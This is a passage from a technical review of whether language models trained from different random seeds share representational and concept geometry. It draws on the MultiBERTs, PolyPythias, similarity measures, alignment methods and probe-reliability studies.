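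Nielsen and colleagues define a stricter distance that does guarantee similar representations when it is small enough. It is based on how much the differences between the two models' log-probabilities vary across inputs and labels, so unlikely labels count too. If this distance is at most $\varepsilon$, a measure of dissimilarity between the representations (0 for a perfect match) is at most $2d\varepsilon$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates in each vector. The bound is informative only when $2d\varepsilon$ is below 1. With 512 coordinates, $\varepsilon$ would have to be below about 0.001, but the two CIFAR-10 runs were about 1.55 apart.

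The worst case may also be rare in large networks. On an artificial classification task with 20 seeds per width, wider networks had more similar representations across seeds, and more similar predictions by the stricter measure. These networks again had two-dimensional representations, so the result is only weak evidence about language models.

### Exact and approximate parallelism

Even if two models make identical predictions, their representations can still differ by an invertible linear map. Such a map keeps exactly parallel steps parallel, but it can make nearly parallel steps point in very different directions.

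Suppose that in one model a concept's direction is $(1, 0.2)$ in one context and $(1, -0.2)$ in another. Their cosine is

$$\frac{1 - 0.04}{1 + 0.04} \approx 0.92.$$

Stretching the second axis fivefold turns the two directions, $(1, 0.2)$ and $(1, -0.2)$, into $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, whose cosine is 0. If the second coordinate of every output vector shrinks fivefold, all the dot products stay the same. The two models then make identical predictions, but the first has a parallelism of 0.92 and the second has a parallelism of 0. In the second model, the direction from one context is useless as a probe in the other context, but a probe along the first axis would still work in both contexts.

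The shared part of the two directions is $(1, 0)$ and the part that differs is $(0, 0.2)$, so their noise-to-signal ratio $\nu$ is 0.04. The fivefold stretch multiplies $\nu$ by 25, which raises it to 1 and reduces the cosine to 0. More generally, a map whose largest stretch is $\kappa$ times its smallest can multiply $\nu = (1-\alpha)/(1+\alpha)$ by at most $\kappa^2$. A twofold stretch could reduce a parallelism of 0.92 to 0.72, but no further.

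The all-or-none theorem puts no limit on $\kappa$, so its guarantee is weakest for the kind of parallelism that researchers find, such as the average alignment of about 0.43 in skip-gram vectors. When Nelson and colleagues compared two Pythia-160M models, an unrestricted linear map fitted only slightly better than a rotation with rescaling. This suggests that the stretch between real runs is modest along high-variance directions. It is weaker evidence about low-variance directions, where a large stretch would hardly affect the average error.

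### How training chooses among equivalent solutions

If two stretched versions of a model have the same loss, the training procedure determines which one a run produces. Shi and colleagues prove this for a linear autoencoder, a network that compresses each input $x$ to a shorter vector $z = Ex$ and reconstructs the input as $Dz$. For any invertible $A$, the pair $AE$ and $DA^{-1}$ gives the same reconstruction as $E$ and $D$. The reconstruction error therefore determines which information $z$ contains, but not $A$. They show that the training procedure determines $A$, and therefore whether the distances between the compressed inputs agree from one run to the next.

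The calculation for word2vec's two sets of vectors shows one way this can happen. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the difference between $EE^{\mathsf T}$ and $D^{\mathsf T}D$ stays constant. If all the weights start close to zero, the two matrices remain nearly equal. At the best reconstruction, this equality forces the rows of $E$ to be perpendicular and of length 1. Every run then produces the same compressed vectors up to a rotation, so all distances agree. If the weights start large, the difference between the two matrices is random and varies from run to run, so each run stretches the compressed vectors differently and the distances disagree, even though the reconstructions are equally good.

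The training objective can also matter. In a second theoretical model, Shi and colleagues compared two learners with different contrastive objectives, which pull related items together and push unrelated ones apart. With enough data, the learners agreed on the order of the distances but not on their sizes. Shi and colleagues registered their main predictions in advance, and thousands of training runs of the two theoretical models confirmed them. Several of the predictions failed in trained networks that did not meet the theorems' assumptions.

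Language models also do not meet those assumptions. Under Adam and similar optimisers, the two matrices no longer change at the same rate, so small initial weights do not by themselves rule out a stretch that differs from seed to seed.

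## The 25 MultiBERTs

We can't tell from theory alone whether separately trained language models share their geometry, and for years most studies of BERT relied on a single released copy. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) released 25 new copies in *The MultiBERTs*, each trained with a different random seed. BERT learns by filling in missing words and by judging whether one passage follows another. Each copy has 12 layers and 768-dimensional vectors, and was trained for two million steps on the same books and Wikipedia articles. The seed changes both the starting weights and the order of the data, so comparing the runs can't separate the two effects. The release also includes 28 checkpoints from earlier in training for each of five runs.

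The copies usually behave alike on familiar kinds of text. Sellam and colleagues fine-tuned them (trained them briefly on a specific task) on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the first sentence may imply the second, contradict it or do neither. Models from different pretraining seeds gave the same answer 90.1% of the time, compared with 93.6% for models that shared a pretraining seed and differed only in fine-tuning. Agreement fell to 81.9% and 88.3%, respectively, on examples designed to defeat simple shortcuts.

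### The multi-bootstrap

A finding from one BERT may hold for the training recipe in general or only for that copy. Sellam and colleagues devised a statistical test for this, the multi-bootstrap, which treats the seeds as a random sample, just like the test examples. If $\hat L(S_j)$ is the test score of the model with seed $S_j$, the estimate for the recipe is the average over all $n_s$ seeds:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n_s}\sum_{j=1}^{n_s}\hat L(S_j).$$

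To estimate the error in this average, the program draws $n_s$ seeds with replacement from the available ones, resamples the test examples in the same way, and recalculates the average. The spread of the averages over about 1,000 repetitions reflects the choice of both seeds and examples.

To compare two recipes, the program calculates the difference between them in each repetition. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the difference has the wrong sign. If every model from the second recipe is a modified version of one from the first, the program uses the same seeds for both recipes in each repetition. Otherwise, it draws seeds for each recipe separately.

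### Gender bias across the 25 seeds

Sellam and colleagues applied the test to gender bias in coreference, the task of working out which person a pronoun refers to. They froze BERT and trained a two-layer classifier on its vectors, then ran the classifier on Winogender, a set of 720 sentences that pair 60 occupations with male, female and neutral pronouns. The bias score is the correlation between the classifier's gender preference for each occupation and the real share of women in it. A score of 0 means the preferences are unrelated to the employment figures.

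The scores ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7, although accuracy hardly varied (62.6 ± 1.2%). Some of this range could come from the classifiers, which also start from random weights, so Sellam and colleagues trained five per BERT and averaged their scores, which gave 0.45 ± 0.11. They then averaged random groups of five classifiers, regardless of pretraining seed, and got 0.45 ± 0.05. If pretraining seed made no difference, the two spreads should have been about equal. The first had almost five times the variance of the second, so most of the variation came from differences between the BERTs.

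As a further check, they trained 25 more classifiers on each of five BERTs. Seed 0 averaged 0.368 and seed 1 averaged 0.571, a significant difference ($p = 0.009$). They chose this pair after seeing that seed 1 stood apart from the other four, so the p-value somewhat overstates the evidence. The comparison across all 25 seeds doesn't have this problem.

Seeds also matter when researchers try to remove the bias. Sellam and colleagues trained each BERT for another 50,000 steps on text with randomly swapped gendered pronouns, which lowered the average score from 0.423 to 0.261 ($p = 0.001$). Training 25 new models from scratch on such text lowered it by a further 0.064. That extra reduction looked significant when they resampled only the seeds ($p = 0.005$), but not when they also resampled the occupations ($p = 0.132$).

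An earlier paper, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), also found that five identically trained copies of a larger BERT differed in their stereotypical associations.

### Biased behaviour and the gender direction

Although these results measure behaviour, the gap in average score between seeds 0 and 1 is evidence that their vectors differ by more than a rotation. If the vectors were exact rotations of each other, classifiers trained on them from random starting weights should reach nearly the same average score.

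A difference in bias score between two models does not show that their gender directions differ. As with the bias scores of word embeddings, the direction could be the same in both models while a word such as "nurse" lies further along it in one. Two models with the same bias score could also have quite different gender directions.

Testing the direction itself would require fitting one in every model. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) does this for successive checkpoints of a Dutch BERT by fitting a linear probe to the vectors of male and female words, using only unambiguous words so that other meanings don't add noise. With the MultiBERTs, one could fit a gender direction in several contexts per model and check whether these directions are equally parallel in all 25 models.

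### What similarity scores show about BERT seeds

Similarity measures compare the vectors directly. To find out which to trust, Ding and colleagues tested three of them on ten other BERTs, which another group had pretrained from different seeds. They first checked whether the same layer is more similar across two seeds than different layers are within one network. PWCCA, the weighted form of canonical correlation analysis, placed layer 7 of one model further from layer 7 of another than from any other layer of its own network. CKA gave a much more intuitive result, with layer 7 closer to its counterpart in the other model than to layers 4 or 10 of its own. With Procrustes distance, the difference between layers exceeded the difference between seeds only when the layers were four or five apart.

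In their second test, Ding and colleagues deleted a layer's principal components one after another, starting with the smallest, and compared what was left with the original layer. They noted when the distance first exceeded the typical distance between two seeds. They also trained a probe to classify the sentiment of film reviews from the remaining components. With the last layer intact, the probe was 80% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

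| Measure | Components deleted before the distance exceeded that between seeds | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

In a BERT layer, CKA is barely sensitive to anything outside the few largest components, as its formula would suggest. PWCCA is too sensitive, probably because it still gives considerable weight to small components, which vary with the random initialization. A low PWCCA score could therefore reflect differences in directions that hardly matter.

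Ding and colleagues also checked how well each measure tracks differences in what models can do. Across their language tests, the average rank correlation was 0.580 for Procrustes, 0.557 for CKA and 0.544 for PWCCA. Procrustes' lead was small and may not carry over to other models. In one test from *ReSi* (2024), a later benchmark, correlations across two datasets and two models (BERT and its relative ALBERT) ranged from −0.09 to 0.34 for Procrustes, from 0.07 to 0.48 for CKA and from −0.42 to 0.56 for PWCCA.

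### Aligning the models with an invertible network

The measures above consider only linear relations between models. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *All Roads Lead to Rome?*, allowed much more flexible ones. Under their "bijection hypothesis", two models count as perfectly similar if a smooth map with a smooth inverse carries the vectors of one onto those of the other. To look for such a map, they trained an invertible neural network. Each of its layers leaves the first $k$ coordinates of a vector $e$ unchanged and uses them to stretch and shift the rest:

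$$e'_{1:k} = e_{1:k}, \qquad e'_{k+1:K} = e_{k+1:K}\odot\exp\big(s(e_{1:k})\big) + t(e_{1:k}).$$

Here $K$ is the total number of coordinates, $s$ and $t$ are learned functions, and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. To undo a layer, one subtracts $t$ and divides by $\exp(s)$. Both can be calculated from the first $k$ coordinates, which the layer leaves unchanged.

Ren and colleagues first tried the method on artificial data. They passed real BERT vectors through an invertible network with random weights, then used each method to recover the relation between the original and transformed vectors. The trained invertible network left a distance of 0.006, compared with 0.14 for SVCCA, 0.31 for CCA and PWCCA, and 1.09 for linear regression. The test shows that the fitting procedure works, but it provides no evidence that two real BERTs are related in this way. It also heavily favours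 the invertible network, because a network of the same kind produced the data.

For real text, they averaged the token vectors in each sentence and aligned eight pairs of MultiBERTs. These are the average distances on sentences left out of the fit:

| Method | MNLI | Film reviews | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | 0.153 | 0.254 | 0.150 |
| SVCCA | 0.118 | 0.200 | 0.085 |
| Linear regression | 0.102 | 0.090 | 0.064 |
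| PWCCA | 0.053 | 0.088 | 0.039 |
| Invertible network | 0.046 | 0.052 | 0.031 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.037 | 0.045 | 0.026 |

The invertible network beat every linear method, but on MNLI its lead over PWCCA was only 0.007, and results for individual pairs varied by several times that. An ordinary network, which need not be invertible, fitted even better, so a good fit is not specific to invertible maps.

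The rows are also hard to compare. Linear regression finds the linear map with the smallest error on its training data, so no other linear method should do better there. But on the MNLI training sentences, PWCCA's distance was 0.055, lower than linear regression's 0.100. The methods may have centred or scaled the vectors differently. If so, we can't tell from the table how much of the relation between two BERTs is nonlinear.

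Ren and colleagues then tested whether the aligned vectors were usable. They took two fine-tuned models, mapped the last-layer vectors of one into the space of the other, and fed them to the second model's classifier. With the invertible network, accuracy was 76% on MNLI, 74% on film reviews and 86% on paraphrases. Linear regression gave 37%, 54% and 46%, close to guessing. The ordinary network reached only 30% on MNLI, even though it had fitted the sentence vectors best in the distance test. Evidently, mapped vectors can be close to their targets on average and still have errors in the directions that matter to the classifier.

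### Layers, attention and fine-tuning

Ren and colleagues applied the invertible network to all 25 models and found that the early layers agreed best. On MNLI, the distance after alignment was about 0.02 in layers 1 to 6, then rose from 0.03 to more than 0.06 in layers 7 to 12. They suggest that early layers learn simple features common to all text, while later layers handle meanings that allow more than one representation. But they did not divide the distances by the spread of the vectors. If sentence vectors are more spread out in the later layers, the same relative error would produce a larger distance.

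This caveat matters even more for their result on attention weights. The distances there were only 0.0002 to 0.0004, and Ren and colleagues concluded that attention is far more consistent than the vectors. But attention weights and activations are on different scales, so a ratio of 100 between the distances doesn't mean that attention is 100 times as consistent.

Fine-tuning left the early layers and the attention weights about as similar as before, but raised the distance in the later layers to as much as 0.12. Some of that increase may again be due to scale, since fine-tuning tends to move sentences that need different answers further apart. Even so, concept directions from the later layers of one fine-tuned BERT probably transfer less reliably to another than directions from the early layers.

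### How an invertible map can bend parallel steps

A good fit from an invertible network would not show that two models share their concept geometry. Suppose that in one model man, woman, king and queen lie on a line at (−2, 0), (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0). Both gender steps are (1, 0), so their parallelism is 1. A single layer of the invertible network can add the square of the first coordinate to the second, sending $(x, y)$ to $(x, y + x^2)$. The words move to (−2, 4), (−1, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 4), and the gender steps become (1, −3) and (1, 3). Their cosine is

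$$\frac{1 - 9}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{10}} = -0.8.$$

Subtracting $x^2$ restores the original positions, so under the bijection hypothesis the two models are perfectly similar. But a gender direction taken from "man" and "woman" in the second model would place "king" further towards the female side than "queen".

The hypothesis is also too easy to satisfy. For any finite list of sentences with distinct vectors, some smooth invertible map matches the two models exactly, even if they have nothing in common, so a match is evidence only if it extends to new sentences. The match from Ren and colleagues' method did, with distances about as small on new sentences as on the training ones. The two spaces therefore seem to be related in a regular way, but the relation may not keep parallel steps parallel.

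A rotation has no such freedom, so aligning two models with one is better evidence of shared geometry than a flexible fit. *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models* (2019) used Procrustes to align BERTs trained separately on different languages, with a bilingual dictionary to match the words. Rotating the input embeddings translated words slightly more accurately than the same method did with fastText vectors. However, this result covers only the embedding layer, and a translation can be correct when the two vectors are close neighbours but don't match exactly.

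### Linguistic subspaces in five of the seeds

The most direct comparison of learned directions comes from Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023), in *Subspace Chronicles*. They used the five MultiBERTs that have intermediate checkpoints and trained linear probes for nine tasks, including parts of speech, named entities, topic and sentiment. A probe has one weight vector per class, and together these vectors span a subspace of the model's 768 dimensions. If the columns of $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning two such subspaces, the angles between the subspaces are

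$$\theta_i = \arccos\,\sigma_i\big(Q_A^{\mathsf T}Q_B\big),$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the $i$-th singular value. An angle of 0° means that the subspaces share a direction, and 90° means that they are perpendicular.

For the same task at the same point in training, the angles between seeds were consistently above 80°. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues also retrained the early part of each run from the original starting weights on slightly different data, and the angles between those models and the originals were only about 60°. They concluded that the starting weights affect the representations more than small changes in the data do.

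That is true of the coordinates, but the comparison does not show it for the geometry, because Müller-Eberstein and colleagues did not align the models first. A random rotation in 768 dimensions makes a small subspace nearly perpendicular to the original, as it does a single direction, so we would expect angles above 80° even if the five models had identical concept geometry. Two runs with the same starting weights begin in the same coordinate frame, which could explain why their angles were smaller.

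Some of their other results don't depend on the coordinates. Probe accuracy and the average depth of the layers the probes relied on both differed little between seeds. Models trained from different seeds therefore seem to make the same linguistic information available at similar depths.

The study also found that, within a model, the subspaces for parts of speech and syntactic relations overlapped heavily, while the subspace for topic was more separate. Comparing the angles between these subspaces across the five seeds would test whether the models arrange the tasks in the same way, without having to align the models. The result would be approximate, because the probes' training favours weights that use few coordinates, and a rotation changes which weights those are.

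### Comparing seeds through their vocabulary

Another way to avoid alignment is to describe a vector by its relation to words. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) multiplies a weight vector $v$ by the model's embedding matrix $E$, which gives one score per vocabulary item. Rotating the model doesn't change these scores, and they refer to the same items in every MultiBERT because the models share a vocabulary.

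The study correlated the scores of weight vectors from two seeds, averaged the absolute correlations for each pair of layers, and looked for the best one-to-one matching of layers. For both attention and MLP weights, layers tended to match those at the same depth in the other model. Without the multiplication by $E$, the matching looked random. Other pairs of seeds gave the same result. The contrast confirms that comparing raw coordinates can miss similarities between seeds, although averaging over a whole layer does not show whether any particular direction recurs.

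The same multiplication could turn a gender direction into a list of word scores to compare across the 25 models, but it would miss some differences in geometry. As with word2vec's two sets of vectors, stretching one model's vectors and applying the opposite stretch to its embedding matrix leaves the word scores unchanged. Two models could therefore agree on every word score for a concept and still differ in how parallel the concept's steps are.

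## The Pythia models retrained with ten seeds

The PolyPythias models, unlike the MultiBERTs, predict the next token, as current chatbots do. They come in five sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), with ten runs per size, counting the original Pythia model (seed 0). Every run covers about 300 billion tokens of the Pile in 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens each. Van der Wal and colleagues saved 154 checkpoints per run: one before training, ten at powers of two from step 1 to step 512, and one every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 on.

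Each new seed changes both the starting weights and the data order, except in the six extra runs at 160 million parameters. Van der Wal and colleagues label three of these as differing from seed 0 only in their starting weights. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that these three runs did not use different weight seeds, and trained two new models that did. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) tracks how much each kind of training text contributes at each stage of a run, and reports somewhat more variation from data order than from starting weights. That result is in doubt because its weight-only comparison appears to rely on the mislabelled runs, in which the starting weights did not vary.

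### Agreement on individual answers

Equal accuracy does not mean equal answers, so van der Wal and colleagues compared each model's multiple-choice answers with those of seed 0 at the same size. They used Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

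On two sets of science questions, kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. If every question has four options and the models choose each option equally often, a kappa of 0.5 means the models agree on 62.5% of the questions. Some of the disagreement may come from near-ties between answer options, as with the nearest neighbours of word vectors.

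The early peak probably does not mean that the models briefly learned the same thing. At step 1,000 their accuracy has only begun to rise above chance, and van der Wal and colleagues suspect that all the models start by choosing the same wrong answer. Models at this stage rely mainly on how common each word is, which hardly depends on the seed.

The answers also change a lot within a single run. Kappa between a model early in training, at step 10,000, and its final version is only about 0.5, roughly the same as between two finished models trained with different seeds.

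Gender bias also appears early. Between steps 100 and 1,000, the models start to learn grammatical gender agreement and shift sharply towards words for men in simple test sentences. The bias scores varied widely between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues attribute this to unreliable benchmarks, but they did not test that explanation. In the MultiBERTs, most of the variation in bias scores came from the models themselves, so some of the differences between Pythia seeds may be real.

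### Two runs with loss spikes

Van der Wal and colleagues looked for outliers on the four tasks where every model size did better than chance. Only two of the fifty runs, seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million parameters, had an accuracy more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. These were also the only runs with loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training loss.

To see what went wrong, van der Wal and colleagues described each checkpoint by 14 statistics of its weights, such as their average size and variance. They then fitted a hidden Markov model, which assigned each checkpoint to one of five states. Stable runs passed through the states in order. The runs with seeds 3 and 4 entered one of the states too early, skipped the next and later returned to an earlier state. They deviated from the usual order long before their accuracy dropped.

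When the accuracy did drop, the singular values of the weight matrices changed abruptly. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches different directions, so the concept geometry of these two models may well have changed too. Including them in a comparison could make the 410-million-parameter models look much less consistent than the other eight runs are. Leaving them out would limit the comparison to runs that didn't fail, even though the two failures were unplanned. It is best to report results with and without them.

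### Similar curves and shared directions

The part of the study closest to concept directions uses linear probes. Van der Wal and colleagues applied the method that Müller-Eberstein and colleagues had used on the MultiBERTs to seven tasks: coreference, syntactic dependencies, named entities, parts of speech, semantic tags, sentiment and topic. For each token $x$, the method combines the vectors $h_l(x)$ from all layers into one,

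$$h(x) = \sum_l \alpha_l\,h_l(x),$$

and trains a linear classifier on the result. Training adjusts the layer weights $\alpha_l$ together with the classifier, and penalises complicated classifiers. The study reports three measures:

| Measure | What it compares | Course over training |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score | The probe's labels with the correct ones | Rises quickly between steps 1,000 and 10,000, then mostly level |
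| Codelength ratio | How compactly a probe can encode the labels, using the trained model and the untrained one | Improves from about step 1,000, stable by about step 10,000 |
| Subspace angle | The probe's subspace at one checkpoint with its subspace at the previous checkpoint of the same run | Rises until step 1,000, level until step 10,000, then falls to about 20° |

The curves look very similar for all ten seeds. Their shapes are also similar across model sizes, with average correlations between sizes of 0.99 for the F1 score, 0.98 for the codelength ratio and 0.94 for the angle.

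None of these measurements compares the vectors of one seed with those of another, so they do not support van der Wal and colleagues' conclusion that token representations remain similar across seeds. If the same random rotation were applied to every checkpoint of one run, new probes would reach about the same F1 scores and codelengths, and the angles between successive checkpoints would stay about the same, but each concept direction would be nearly perpendicular to the original.

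Two runs with matching curves could also differ in their concept geometry, which a rotation would preserve. The angle between the directions for sentiment and topic could be 80° in one run and 50° in the other, with each probe equally accurate in both. Parallelism could differ too, because a probe trained on a mixture of contexts can be equally accurate in two models with very different parallelism, as in the earlier example of a fivefold stretch.

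The curves do show that, for these seven tasks, a linear probe can extract about the same amount of information from every seed at about the same time. Shared directions require this, because if sentiment were readable in only half the seeds, its direction could not be the same in all of them.

The final angle of 20° is the change from one checkpoint to the next within a run, not the difference between two seeds. It still allows a lot of movement over a whole run. If a direction turned by 20° at each comparison, each time towards an unrelated direction, its cosine with the original would be 0.94 after one interval but only 0.54 after ten, an angle of about 57°. Some of the 20° may also be noise from training a new probe each time. The angles roughly follow the learning rate, which determines the size of each training step. Both peak around step 2,000 and then decline, so the directions may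 settle down partly because the schedule makes the steps smaller.

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues compared probes from different MultiBERT seeds without aligning the models. Nobody has published the same comparison for these Pythia probes, with or without alignment.

### How far apart the predictions are

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the full next-token distributions of PolyPythias models instead of their answers to test questions. They calculated the KL divergence between the predictions of two seeds and averaged it over pairs of seeds and over 4,662 tokens of text from the Pile. The result goes through four phases:

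| Phase | Steps | Divergence between seeds | Predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 to 16 | Almost constant | All tokens about equally likely |
| Sharp convergence | 16 to 256 | Falls sharply | Each token about as likely as it is common, whatever the context |
| Sharp divergence | 256 to 2,000 | Rises sharply | Increasingly based on context |
| Slow reconvergence | From 2,000 | Falls slowly in larger models, mostly level in the smallest | Better use of text much earlier in the context |

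The loss falls throughout, so during the third phase the models become more accurate while becoming less alike. For example, suppose that in some context the next token is "the" with probability 0.9 and "a" with probability 0.1. Two early models both give each token 0.5. The KL divergence between the models is 0, and the divergence of the true distribution from each is 0.37. Later, one model gives "the" a probability of 0.75 and the other gives it 0.97. The divergence from the true distribution has dropped to 0.07 for the first model and 0.05 for the second, but the divergence between the two models has risen to 0.34.

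In the last phase, predictions from different seeds become similar again, and this happens faster in larger models. The smallest models learn a great deal during training, but their predictions end up differing across seeds about as much as they did before training. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that a model may need a certain size to learn a stable distribution.

To save computing power, they used only seeds 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. At 410 million parameters, seed 3 is one of the two outliers, and it appears in four of the ten possible pairs. The largest models may therefore agree better than the published curve suggests. The first phases also occur while the learning rate is still rising, so their timing may partly depend on the training schedule.

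The MultiBERTs also went through the later phases, diverging and then slowly converging again. Their checkpoints skip from the start to step 20,000, so they can't show whether the earlier phases occurred too. The Pythia models followed broadly the same course on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences as on ordinary text.

Fehlauer and colleagues then grouped the contexts by the actual next token. When that token was common, the seeds stayed fairly close after the second phase, but when it was rare, they diverged and ended further apart than they had been before training. The seeds also agreed more before function words, such as determiners and prepositions, than before nouns, verbs and adjectives. Function words tend to be common, but a regression that included both frequency and part of speech supported both findings.

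This is not encouraging for concept directions, which usually come from content words such as "king" and "queen". But the grouping compares whole distributions at places where a rare word follows. It does not measure how much two seeds differ in the probability of "queen" itself, or in the ratio between the probabilities of "king" and "queen", which matters more for the direction between them.

### Theorems that need identical predictions

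These results limit how far the all-or-none theorem of Marconato and colleagues applies to real training runs. The theorem covers models with exactly the same next-token distribution. The Pythia seeds do not meet that condition at any size, and the smallest models do not approach it in the last phase of training.

One might hope that a small KL divergence would be enough, but the construction by Nielsen and colleagues rules this out as a general guarantee. A follow-up by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, shows what closeness would be enough. A logit is the score $f(x)\cdot g(y)$ that a model gives token $y$ before converting scores into probabilities. With $u(x)$ and $u'(x)$ as the lists of all logits in the two models, each shifted to have mean zero, the logit distance is

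$$d_{\text{logit}} = \sqrt{\mathbb E_x\,\lVert u(x)-u'(x)\rVert^2}.$$

If this distance is small enough, the final vectors of the two models are close to being linear maps of each other. KL divergence also limits the logit distance, provided that neither model gives any token a probability below some $\tau$ (which must be less than 1/3):

$$d_{\text{logit}}^2 \le \frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

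In practice this limit is far too loose. If $\tau$ is one in a million and the KL divergence is only 0.01, the formula allows the two models' logits to differ by about 12 on a typical token in a vocabulary of 50,000. But the logarithms of two probabilities between one in a million and 1 can't differ by more than about 14 anyway. So even when two models' predictions are this similar, the limit guarantees almost nothing about their geometry.

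Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues also found the problem in trained networks. They trained "student" networks on images to reproduce a teacher network's predictions. Students that minimised KL divergence lost much of the teacher's linear structure, including concepts that a linear probe could read from the teacher, while those that matched the teacher's logits kept more of that structure.

None of this shows that the Pythia seeds have different geometries. A theorem's conclusion may still be true when its condition fails, for example because training favors some solutions over others. Nelson and colleagues could match two Pythia-160M models fairly well with a rotation and a change of scale, even though the models' predictions presumably differed. Testing whether separate runs share their geometry requires measuring it directly, as McCann did by fitting rotations between nine Pythia-70m models.

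### Attention heads that form at the same time in different layers

Ambiguous words offer another way to compare seeds. For example, "lamb" means food in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked for attention heads that help Pythia models tell such meanings apart. For each of 504 pairs of sentences, they measured the cosine distance between a model's two vectors for the ambiguous noun, then checked how well these distances predicted human judgements of how related the two meanings were. They also measured how strongly each head attended from the noun to the word that settles its meaning.

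They repeated these measurements at all 154 checkpoints of nine Pythia-14M seeds. In every seed, attention changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and the match with human judgements changed sharply at similar points. The location of the head that attended most to the deciding word was less consistent. It was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest.

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, also by Trott, provides terms for this pattern. Two models can share a mechanism in function, if a component in each does the same job, in time, if it appears at the same stage of training, and in location, if it is in the same layer or at a similar relative depth. Trott tested time and location on simpler heads, which attend to the token immediately before the current one, in nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes. These heads formed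 at around step 1,000 in every size, and in the 14-million-parameter models they again occupied either layer 3 or layer 4.

The seeds do agree in timing, but less closely than one of the figures suggests. The curves of attention over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same model size. Curves that all start low, rise at about the same step and then level off will correlate highly almost regardless of their details. Even models of different sizes had an average correlation of 0.95.

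The evidence for agreement in function is weaker, because Rivière and Trott tested it in only one of the 14-million-parameter models, the original Pythia run. Disabling two heads in layer 3 made that model's distances match human judgements less well, and the effect was larger than that of disabling two other heads in the same layer. For the nine other seeds, the only evidence is that a head attends to the right word, which can be misleading. When Rivière and Trott changed "friendly lamb" to "friendly sort of lamb", one of the two heads in the original model attended mainly to "of", so it was largely attending to the previous token. The original model's distances also explained only 15% of the variation in human judgements, compared with about 60% for the best Pythia model.

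Trott lists two more kinds of agreement: whether a component interacts with other components in the same way, and whether a function or concept has the same geometric arrangement in the model's weights or activations. Neither study measured the second kind, which includes shared concept geometry.

The difference in location still matters for measurement. If a researcher computes a direction from food to animal meanings in the residual stream after layer 3 in all nine seeds, the head that most strongly connects "marinated" to "lamb" will be in a later layer in about half of them. The direction could then look weak or badly aligned in those seeds, even if all nine models had the same geometry one layer later. A fair comparison would therefore test several layers in each model before attributing a difference to the seed.

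## How much of the geometry comes from the measuring method

Like the choice of layer, the choice of example texts can make two seeds look different. A concept direction is estimated from a limited set of texts, and another set would give a somewhat different direction in the same model. Other choices can make two seeds look alike, because some geometric patterns appear even among random vectors. A comparison between models therefore needs two baselines: how much a direction changes when it is estimated again from different texts in the same model, and how much structure the method finds when there is no learned concept.

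### Measuring a direction twice in one model

*Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (Said, Oguntade and colleagues, 2026) measured the first baseline for sentiment in English, Hausa and Yoruba. For each language, the researchers had 100 pairs of messages on 25 topics, with one pleased and one annoyed message in each pair. They ran the messages through three versions of Google's Gemma 4 model and through AfroLlama.

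They chose a layer using ten of the topics and kept the other fifteen for the test. They split those fifteen at random into groups of seven and eight, averaged the difference between pleased and annoyed messages within each group, and took the cosine between the two averages. The mean cosine over 100 such splits is the split-half agreement. All four pairs on a topic stayed in the same half, so the halves could not agree merely because they shared a topic. These are the results for vectors taken at the last token of natively written messages:

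| Language | Split-half agreement across the four models |
|---|---|
| English | 0.737 to 0.870 |
| Hausa | 0.589 to 0.762 |
| Yoruba | 0.101 to 0.399 |

Said and colleagues repeated the procedure with the topics divided in other ways. The languages ranked in the same order in all 77 complete comparisons, but the agreement values varied a good deal. For one Gemma model, agreement in Yoruba ranged from −0.117 to 0.275.

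It is not clear why Yoruba did so badly. The models' tokenizers split its words into nearly three pieces on average, compared with 1.14 for English, but the models were probably also trained on different amounts of text in each language. Different authors also wrote about different topics, so a split between topics is partly a split between authors.

High agreement can also be misleading. When Said and colleagues averaged over all tokens instead of using the last one, AfroLlama reached 0.943 on the Yoruba topics used for choosing a layer. But the resulting direction had an overlap of 0.997 with one that separated long messages from short ones, so they accepted only layers where this overlap was below 0.15.

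### Why a probe can be accurate when its direction is unstable

Linear probes predicted sentiment better than chance even where the direction was unstable. In the Gemma model with a Yoruba agreement of 0.101, a probe at the same layer was 62.5% accurate. A simple model of the noise explains how this can happen. Suppose the two classes are a distance $L$ apart, and individual messages vary by $\sigma$ in each of $d$ dimensions. With $m$ pairs in each half, the expected agreement is roughly

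$$r \approx \frac{L^2}{L^2 + 2d\sigma^2/m}.$$

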